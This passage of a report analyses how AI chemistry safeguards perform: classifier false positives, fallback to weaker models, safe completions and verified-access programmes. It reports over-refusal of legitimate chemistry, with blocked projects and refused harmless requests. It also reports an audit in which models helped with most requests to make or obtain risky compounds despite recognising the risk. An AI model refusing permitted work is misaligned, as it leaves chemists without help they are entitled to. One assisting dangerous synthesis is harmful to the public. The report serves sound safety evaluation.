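| Operational, reference compound | 74.9% | 21.0% | 4.1% |
| Operational, risk compound | 0% | 6.1% | 93.9% |

Across the first two rows, the system allowed 98.3% of descriptive and protective requests. All the requests it wrongly blocked came from two templates. One was for requests to explain the fields on an existing approval form for acquiring a sample, and the other was for requests to edit a factual summary for clarity. These requests mention operations without asking for any. Shao and colleagues suggest training on contrasting examples of paperwork and editing, similar to the paired examples that *HaloGuard 1.0* uses for other subjects.

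The 2,624 operational requests about risk compounds were in effect only 82 test cases, because the system gave the same verdict on all 32 requests about each compound. It intercepted every request about 77 of the compounds and held every request about the other five for review. It allowed none, but with so few cases, the true share of such compounds it would allow could still be nearly 4%.

The 93.9% also depends heavily on the registry. The four scores alone flagged only 52 of the 82 compounds (63%), and the registry supplied the other 25. The registry can't flag a compound that regulators haven't yet listed. A historical test without a registry used only the regulations in force before each compound was scheduled. Structural similarity and physical properties flagged 90 of the 107 compounds in that test. They flagged 57 of the 58 with a core structure that regulators had already dealt with,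 but only 33 of the 49 with a new one. Adding the two activity predictions didn't improve the total.

The main limitation is that the test provides little evidence about chemical weapons. Medicines and psychoactive drugs make up 88.5% of the 3,344 compounds in the researchers' collection, and only 31 compounds (0.9%) come from sources labelled as the Convention's Schedules. The researchers also chose the twelve targets for the activity predictions with psychoactive drugs in mind. The division between actions might carry over to weapons chemistry, since explaining and making are different whatever the compound, but the figures for recognising dangerous compounds may not carry over.

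### What the held quarter means for a working chemist

The system stopped 25.1% of operational requests about reference compounds. It stopped every such request about 103 of the 410 compounds and none about the other 307. A chemist whose project depends on one of the 103 couldn't get any help to make or buy it, while a chemist who works only with the other compounds might never notice the safeguard.

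Most projects involve several compounds, which makes a hold more likely. If a chemist needed ten compounds picked at random from a large set like this one, the chance that the system would stop work on at least one is

$$1 - \left(\frac{307}{410}\right)^{10} \approx 94\%.$$

Chemists don't choose compounds at random, and common solvents and reagents would probably trigger fewer false positives than these biologically active molecules. But a false-positive rate that seems tolerable for single requests can interrupt most projects.

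How often the system refuses harmless requests also depends on what people ask. If the test's rates held in practice, it would block about 3% of requests from a student who asked about making or buying something 5% of the time, and about 13% from a chemist who did so half the time. The system blocks the chemist more often because of the actions requested, whereas a topic list that covers school chemistry better than professional chemistry would do so because the subject is harder.

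Much of this over-refusal looks fixable. The system flagged 17 of the 103 compounds because of their scores and sent the other 86 to review because it couldn't settle their identity or regulatory status. With better records, it could clear most of those 86 without a change to the threshold. If it cleared all of them, the share stopped would fall to about 4%, close to the 5% that the threshold was meant to permit.

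However, the 74.9% that got through depended on a lenient rule, which cleared a compound if it was absent from the system's partial US list and its scores raised no concern. In the historical test, the system had no such list and allowed no operational requests about reference compounds. It intercepted about 4% to 5% of them and sent the rest to review. A developer that required proof of a compound's legal status would therefore block far more legitimate chemistry.

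### Models that recognise a risk and help anyway

Shao and colleagues tested whether 22 language models could make both judgements themselves, using 100 risk compounds and 200 reference compounds that had shown no activity in toxicity assays. In separate conversations, they asked each model to identify a compound and to help make, prepare or obtain it. They labelled the answers by hand.

The models had some information about the risk. Their responses mentioned regulatory status for 64.9% of the risk compounds and only 5.5% of the reference compounds. But the models gave substantial help with 74.8% of the operational requests about risk compounds, compared with 90.5% for reference compounds.

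Mentioning regulatory status also made little difference to whether a model helped. Models helped in 73.2% of the cases where they had mentioned it and 77.8% of those where they hadn't. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 17 points less help to 8 points more, so the test can't rule out a moderate effect. Two models mentioned regulatory status at almost the same rate, 85% and 81%, yet one helped in 96% of cases and the other in 10%. The two tasks took place in separate conversations, so the audit doesn't show what a model would do after stating the risk in the same conversation.

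The audit also measured over-refusal and found that the models explicitly refused 6.1% of operational requests about the reference compounds. GPT-5.4 mini accounted for 108 of the 267 refusals. Reference compounds that resembled risky ones drew slightly fewer refusals (5.4%) than those that didn't (6.8%). As in the *SafeMol* study, structural resemblance doesn't explain which harmless compounds a model refuses.

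The DualChem benchmark provides similar evidence from ambiguous questions. Sehwag reports that, across the models tested, recognising a risk was only weakly connected to refusing to answer.

A more serious finding appears in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), where Sehwag says the researchers expected more refusals when the risk was high and the benefit low, and more answers in the opposite case. They didn't find that pattern. A model whose refusals don't depend on risk and benefit will turn away some useful work while helping with some dangerous work. (The answers were not always useful to anyone: the models averaged about 50% accuracy, and the best reached about 67%.)

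### Labels near the boundary

The weak agreement between models' and experts' severity ratings in DualChem also matters for training classifiers, because developers often use language models to write and check the examples near the boundary.

Suppose a model gives examples near the boundary the wrong label with probability $e$, equally often in both directions. A classifier trained on a balanced set of them would ideally give the harmful ones a score of $1-e$ and the harmless ones a score of $e$. The gap between the two is

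$$(1-e) - e = 1 - 2e.$$

With perfect labels the gap is 1, but it shrinks to 0.4 if 30% of the labels are wrong. Smaller differences in wording can then push a request across the threshold in either direction. Labelling more examples in the same way wouldn't restore the gap.

The errors may also lean toward underrating harm. In *OpenSafeIntent* (2026), an automated grader rated the harm in models' answers to dual-use prompts an average of 0.71 points lower than human raters did, on a scale from 0 to 3. The human raters were computer science students, not chemists, so their ratings don't show what an expert would consider harmful. But if label checkers have the same bias, too many dangerous examples would get a harmless label. *SciHazard* attributes automated judges' errors to a lack of scientific expertise, which leads them to rely on surface wording.

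Developers should have chemists label the examples near the boundary, and record disagreements instead of forcing a single label. They could also ask models specific questions, such as "Is the user asking how to make this?" and "Is this compound on the list?", whose answers are easier to check than an overall rating of danger.

It is better to check whether a compound is a listed precursor in a registry than to rely on a model's memory. Shao and colleagues asked eight models directly whether each of four listed chemicals was a precursor. Of the 64 answers, 44 correctly identified the chemical as a precursor, but only seven cited a regulation that applied. Some gave toxicity as the reason, although a chemical can be toxic without being a listed precursor.

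### Laboratory safety, toxicology and synthesis compared

The table applies each kind of rule to four questions. The entries follow from the rules as written, and a trained classifier might behave differently.

| Question | Anthropic's 2025 topic list | Compound alone | Action and compound |
|---|---|---|---|
| How should our plant store this Schedule 3 chemical? | Unclear, since the list names everyday chemicals | Block | Allow |
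| How does this nerve agent affect the body? | Allow a basic answer; unclear beyond that | Block | Allow |
| How can I improve the yield of this medicine? | Unclear | Allow if the medicine isn't listed | Allow if the medicine is cleared |
| How do I make this Schedule 1 chemical to test gas masks? | Block | Block | Intercept |

For laboratory safety questions, judging the action removes the false positives that alarming names cause, but it may add others when a question names no compound. Every request in the ChemGuard-MS test included a compound, and the system's rule sends inputs with an unresolved structure to review before it evaluates the action. A system like this could therefore send a general question about gloves or ventilation to review, although a topic list handles such questions easily.

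Toxicologists gain the most, because they mainly need explanations of dangerous compounds. But the rule can also add false negatives, because the first row allows descriptive requests without limiting the detail in the answer, and some descriptions are detailed enough to help someone who intends harm. OpenAI's *Model Spec* limits that detail by ruling out step-by-step instructions. A developer could combine the two approaches by allowing the question and using an output classifier to check the answer.

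A system that judges the compound helps chemists who ask how to synthesize something plainly harmless, because advanced vocabulary no longer counts against them. It can still block work on compounds that look risky or have incomplete records, and it can miss a dangerous compound unlike any that regulators have listed. A classifier that also judges the wording might detect a harmful aim that the compound doesn't reveal, as in the pair of questions about bleach.

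Writing the combined rule into a text classifier's policy may not be enough. Shao and colleagues gave gpt-oss-safeguard a policy that blocked operational help with controlled or hazardous substances and allowed questions about their properties and safe handling. In a deliberately difficult test with 13 risk compounds and 13 controls, it blocked about 9% of the requests about risk compounds and 7% of those about controls. Llama Guard, which received no chemistry policy, blocked 26% and 34%, so it blocked requests about the safer group more often. The policy for gpt-oss-safeguard included the compound as a factor, but the model had no registry for looking compounds up.

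None of these rules can settle the question about gas masks, because a defence laboratory and a weapons maker may request the same action on the same compound. So may licensed and illegal manufacturers of a controlled medicine. To tell them apart, a developer needs to know who is asking and whether they have permission.

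## What happens to a question after it is flagged

When a classifier wrongly flags a hospital toxicologist's question, the toxicologist may get a bare refusal, an answer from a weaker model, an answer without the details, or a delay while a person reviews the case. Each of these counts the same in the false-positive rate, though some hinder the toxicologist more than others.

### Refusal and fallback

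An outright refusal leaves the user with only what a textbook or another company's model can supply. If the system falls back to a weaker model instead, the user loses only the difference between that model's answer and the stronger one's. Someone with a harmful aim also gets the weaker model's answer, so fallback is somewhat less safe than refusal.

Suppose a legitimate user gains $b_1$ from the stronger model's answer and $b_2$ from the weaker model's, while a harmful request does damage $h_1$ or $h_2$. If $p$ is the probability that a request is harmful, switching models is worthwhile when

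$$p\,(h_1-h_2) > (1-p)\,(b_1-b_2).$$

For a refusal, $b_2$ and $h_2$ are both zero. If $b_1$ is 1 and $h_1$ is 10,000, the developer should refuse any request with more than about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being harmful. With the same values, if the weaker model provides 90% of the benefit and does half the damage, the developer should switch to it when that chance exceeds about 1 in 50,000.

Sending flagged questions to a weaker model makes each false positive less of a problem for users, but it also gives the developer a reason to flag more questions. Anthropic could launch Fable 5 with almost all biology blocked partly because an older model answered most of those questions. This approach only makes sense if the weaker model is much less useful to an attacker. Anthropic says this is true of Claude Opus 5 in biology, but it didn't make the same comparison for chemistry in its August announcement.

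### How fallback works on Claude Fable

Anthropic's help page covers three Fable models, of which Fable 5.2 is the newest. The outcome of a flag depends on the subject.

| Flagged request | Model that answers |
|---|---|
| Dual-use biology, such as toxicology and drug design, and some chemistry | Opus 5 |
| A narrow set of tasks in developing advanced language models | Opus 5 |
| Offensive cybersecurity | Opus 4.8 |
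| Attempts to extract the model's reasoning | None |

Claude's own apps automatically rerun a flagged request on Opus in the same conversation, show a notice and label the answer with the name of the model that wrote it. The conversation stays on Opus until the user selects Fable again. Going back to Fable may trigger another switch, because the original request is still in the conversation. If users turn off automatic switching, a flag pauses the conversation and they decide what to do next. Opus has its own safeguards, so it may block the request too.

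Companies whose software uses the model through the API have to set up fallback themselves. Until they do, Anthropic responds to a flagged question with a stop reason instead of an answer. The response has status code 200, which normally means success, so software that checks only the code could overlook the block. A student who uses a tutoring app built on Fable might therefore get no answer to a question that Claude's own app would pass to Opus 5.

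API customers may also pay twice. When a biology classifier blocks a request to Fable, Anthropic charges for the blocked request and for the Opus answer at Opus rates. It subtracts a credit from the Opus charge because Opus can't reuse the stored copy of the conversation that Fable had processed. If the block comes partway through an answer, the customer pays for the input and the text Fable had already written.

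The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, web search results, connected services and its memory of the user. A plant chemist who asks for a summary of a safety report could set off a classifier because of a paragraph on page 40, and might not be able to tell which text was responsible. Most tests of over-refusal use short exam questions, so they miss false positives of this kind.

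### What fallback saves

Fallback recovers most of what a student would lose to refusals. In Vals AI's test on GPQA, whose graduate-level questions are harder than most coursework, refusals lowered Fable 5's score by at most 44.4 points. Falling back to Opus 4.8 recovered 37.6 of those points, more than five-sixths of the loss.

A professional chemist with a single question also does fairly well, since Opus 5 refused none of the harmless synthesis requests that Wang and colleagues tried. The safeguards disrupt long tasks more. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports results from Agents' Last Exam, a test of extended work by AI agents, in which Fable 5's safeguards sometimes switched models mid-task. Fable passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed itself, while the pass rate was 17.6% on tasks where the safeguards had diverted work to Opus 4.8. The two groups contained different tasks, so the gap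 may partly reflect differences in difficulty.

Because a conversation stays on Opus after a switch, one false positive can affect many later answers. If each message has an independent chance $f$ of causing a switch, and the user never switches back, the expected number of Fable's answers in a conversation of $n$ messages is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{n}(1-f)^k.$$

When $f$ is 5% and there are 20 messages, Fable writes about 12 of the answers and Opus writes about 8, although the classifier would flag only one of the messages on average.

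The gap between the models also depends on the task. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* compares models on designing new proteins that bind to a target. Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 but with looser safeguards, scored 85.1%, and Opus 5.5 without safeguards scored 82.6%. The difference is small, but Opus 5.5 is newer than the model that receives Fable's flagged chemistry questions, and protein design results may poorly predict performance on work with solvents or catalysts.

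Many researchers want the best model because their problems are hard, but fallback sends their flagged questions to a different one. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reports a swift backlash from AI researchers when they learned that Fable 5 rerouted questions in areas including biological and chemical research. In August, Anthropic offered scientists 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions, but said that researchers in biology and chemistry would be limited to Opus-class models for now.

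### Answers that leave out the dangerous detail

A model can also answer part of a question. OpenAI's method for teaching this, called "safe completions", trains the guarded model itself and uses no separate classifier. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) introduces the method with two questions about setting off pyrotechnics from a distance. Both ask for the same technical details, but one sounds slightly more suspicious. OpenAI's o3, which had learned either to answer a request or to refuse it, answered one in full and refused the other. GPT-5, which was trained with safe completions, answered the more innocent-sounding question without giving the specifications. It referred the user to safety standards and manufacturers' data, and offered a template for the calculation with no numbers in it.

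The training has two stages. First, the model learns from examples to choose between three kinds of response: a direct answer, a high-level answer without operational detail, and a refusal that explains itself and suggests alternatives. Then it practises on further prompts and receives a reward for each response,

$$r = h \cdot s,$$

where $h$ is helpfulness and $s$ is how well the response complies with the safety policy, both between 0 and 1. A refusal can score well on helpfulness if it points the user to something useful.

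A process chemist might ask how to scale up a purification step. If the policy treats the details as harmless, a full answer might score $h=0.9$ and $s=1$, for a reward of 0.9. If the details are dangerous and $s$ falls to 0.2, the reward for that answer is 0.18, and a general explanation with $h=0.6$ and $s=1$ earns a higher reward of 0.6.

Even when the scores are multiplied, a violating answer can earn a higher reward than a safe one. Suppose a general explanation is safe ($s=1$) but nearly useless to the chemist ($h=0.2$), while the full answer is helpful ($h=0.9$) but a less serious violation ($s=0.3$). The safe answer earns 0.2 and the full one earns 0.27. Only an answer with $s=0$ can never earn the higher reward, so how strict the trained model is depends on how harshly OpenAI scores borderline chemistry.

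Yuan and colleagues tested safe completions on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT. In a comparison where only the safety training differed, the method made answers to dual-use prompts safer and slightly more helpful. GPT-5 gave safe answers to dual-use prompts 9 percentage points more often than o3, but the two models differ in many other ways.

A separate test used 620 prompts related to biological risk. In the controlled comparison, the two models were equally safe, and the one trained on safe completions scored about half a point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale. Of GPT-5's unsafe answers, 14.7% posed a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

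Language models graded the answers in these tests, but people reached similar conclusions. Reviewers who had not seen OpenAI's policy compared answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. In the controlled comparison, they rated 90% of the safe-completion answers safe, against 87% for refusal training. They found the safe-completion answer more helpful in 53% of cases and the refusal-trained model's answer more helpful in 30%. On openly malicious prompts about illicit behaviour, however, the automatic graders rated the safe-completion model slightly less safe. Yuan and colleagues think the extra failures were probably minor, but a developer worried about chemical weapons would want to check that.

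They report no separate result for chemistry, and their helpfulness scale may not show whether a chemist got the information they needed. A response scores 3 out of 4 if it partly addresses the request or offers a suitable alternative. That may be enough for a student who wants to know why a reaction is dangerous, but a process chemist who needs a temperature still won't have it.

OpenAI has since written a similar limit on detail into its *Model Spec*, and it still runs a two-stage screening system alongside the trained model. *ALTSTEER* (2026) makes refusals more useful by adding an explanation and constructive alternatives, without changing which questions the model refuses. This is better than a bare apology for a chemist refused by mistake, but it still leaves the question unanswered.

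### Waiting for a person

Human review could correct a classifier's mistake before the system refuses a harmless question. It suits laboratory systems such as ChemGuard-MS, where delaying an operation for an hour may be much better than starting a dangerous one. It suits chat less well, because a student will probably give up before the hour is over.

Human review is also expensive. If a system flags 0.05% of a million requests and a chemist spends five minutes on each, the 500 reviews take about 42 hours. The reviewer starts with the same ambiguous text as the classifier, and can judge it better only by knowing more chemistry or by asking who the user is and what the answer is for. Claude users can report a wrongful block, and Anthropic says these reports help it narrow its safeguards, which may help the next person who asks the same question.

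### Access for verified users

A developer can check who users are once, in advance, and loosen the safeguards for those who pass. Anthropic and OpenAI both now do this for the life sciences.

Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives professionals access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with safeguards that are more permissive for biology. When Fable 5.1 came out, R&D World described the programme as invitation-only, limited to selected US organisations and developed with the US government. Life sciences researchers can now apply for access to Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic provides to vetted organisations.

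OpenAI offers researchers several access routes. *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* covers its general-purpose models. Applicants must prove their identity, affiliation and authority to apply, and show that the research fits their institution's mission. The *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is for selected institutions that already have service agreements. It says the standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for some researchers. The program permits more detailed answers in dual-use areas but still blocks content associated with weaponisation or other acute risks.

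OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes two levels of access to the company's specialised research models. The Discovery tier is for everyday scientific work, such as analysing data and planning experiments, and the Research tier is for advanced biology. Discovery users get an older model and stricter monitoring, and need a further review to move to the Research tier.

| Programme | Who can apply | Chemistry |
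|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program | Life sciences organisations | Not named; drug chemistry probably fits |
| OpenAI's Trusted Access for Biology Research | Organisations with a biology research purpose | Only through uses such as developing medicines and medical countermeasures |
| GPT-Rosalind | Eligible organisations worldwide; laboratories at US universities | Medicinal chemistry named |

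A researcher working on a nerve agent antidote could make a good case for admission to any of these programmes. A chemist who scales up paint or solvent production doesn't clearly fit any of them, even though such work can involve scheduled chemicals. The defence chemist testing gas masks might pass the identity checks and still get no help, because the request is so close to the content that OpenAI blocks for everyone.

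### Checking the institution instead of the prompt

The case for verified access is that a prompt contains almost no evidence about who wrote it. If an attacker is as likely as a toxicologist to claim to be a toxicologist, the claim doesn't help tell them apart. An institution has a legal identity, a research record and staff who can answer questions, and it can accept obligations. OpenAI's biology terms ask organisations to confirm that they have a channel for reporting misconduct, controls on insiders and a named person who oversees access. Organisations must also tell OpenAI within 24 hours if they suspect unauthorised use. These requirements are closer to how inspectors enforce the Chemical Weapons Convention than text classification is.

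The same requirements exclude people without an institution, however legitimate their work. An independent chemist can't supply an organisation's authorisation, and a small company may hesitate to accept OpenAI's terms, which make the customer liable for certain claims if someone misuses its access. Students depend on their supervisors for access. OpenAI allows "institutionally supervised scientific education" under its biology terms, and the head of a US university laboratory can apply for GPT-Rosalind, but a university email address alone doesn't qualify anyone.

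Foreign researchers have had to wait longer for access or have not received it. *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (Fatimah, 2026) reports that in June the US government cleared Mythos 5 only for a group of American organisations. OpenAI limited GPT‑Rosalind to US customers in April and opened it to eligible organisations worldwide in September (*Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research*, 2026). The academic plan is still only for US universities. Anthropic cites a US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain chemical or biological weapons programmes, and such a state could set up a convincing laboratory as a front. That is a reason to examine applications carefully, but nationality is a crude substitute for careful examination.

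Another drawback is reduced privacy. By default, Anthropic keeps prompts to Mythos models and their answers for 30 days to monitor for misuse. When it imposed the same rule on Fable 5 at launch, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a test of abstract reasoning, declined to run its private questions on the model. A drug company may likewise be unwilling to submit an unpublished molecule. Anthropic is developing a system that monitors data stored on the customer's own infrastructure, which should remove much of this objection.

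Stolen accounts are harder to deal with, because looser safeguards make them more valuable. If thieves have a 0.1% chance of taking over any given account in a year, the chance that they get at least one of 5,000 is

$$1-(1-0.001)^{5000} \approx 99.3\%.$$

Verification also does not rule out a real employee with bad intentions, so a developer should keep blocking the most dangerous content even for verified users, as OpenAI does, and watch how approved accounts behave.

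These objections are good reasons to keep verified access small, and it can stay small only if the ordinary classifier works well. A student asking how an antidote works or a paint chemist asking about a solvent shouldn't have to apply for access. Developers could add a separate programme for industrial chemists who work with scheduled chemicals. Governments already declare many of these chemists' plants to the OPCW, which is better evidence of a legitimate purpose than anything a chemist could type into a prompt.
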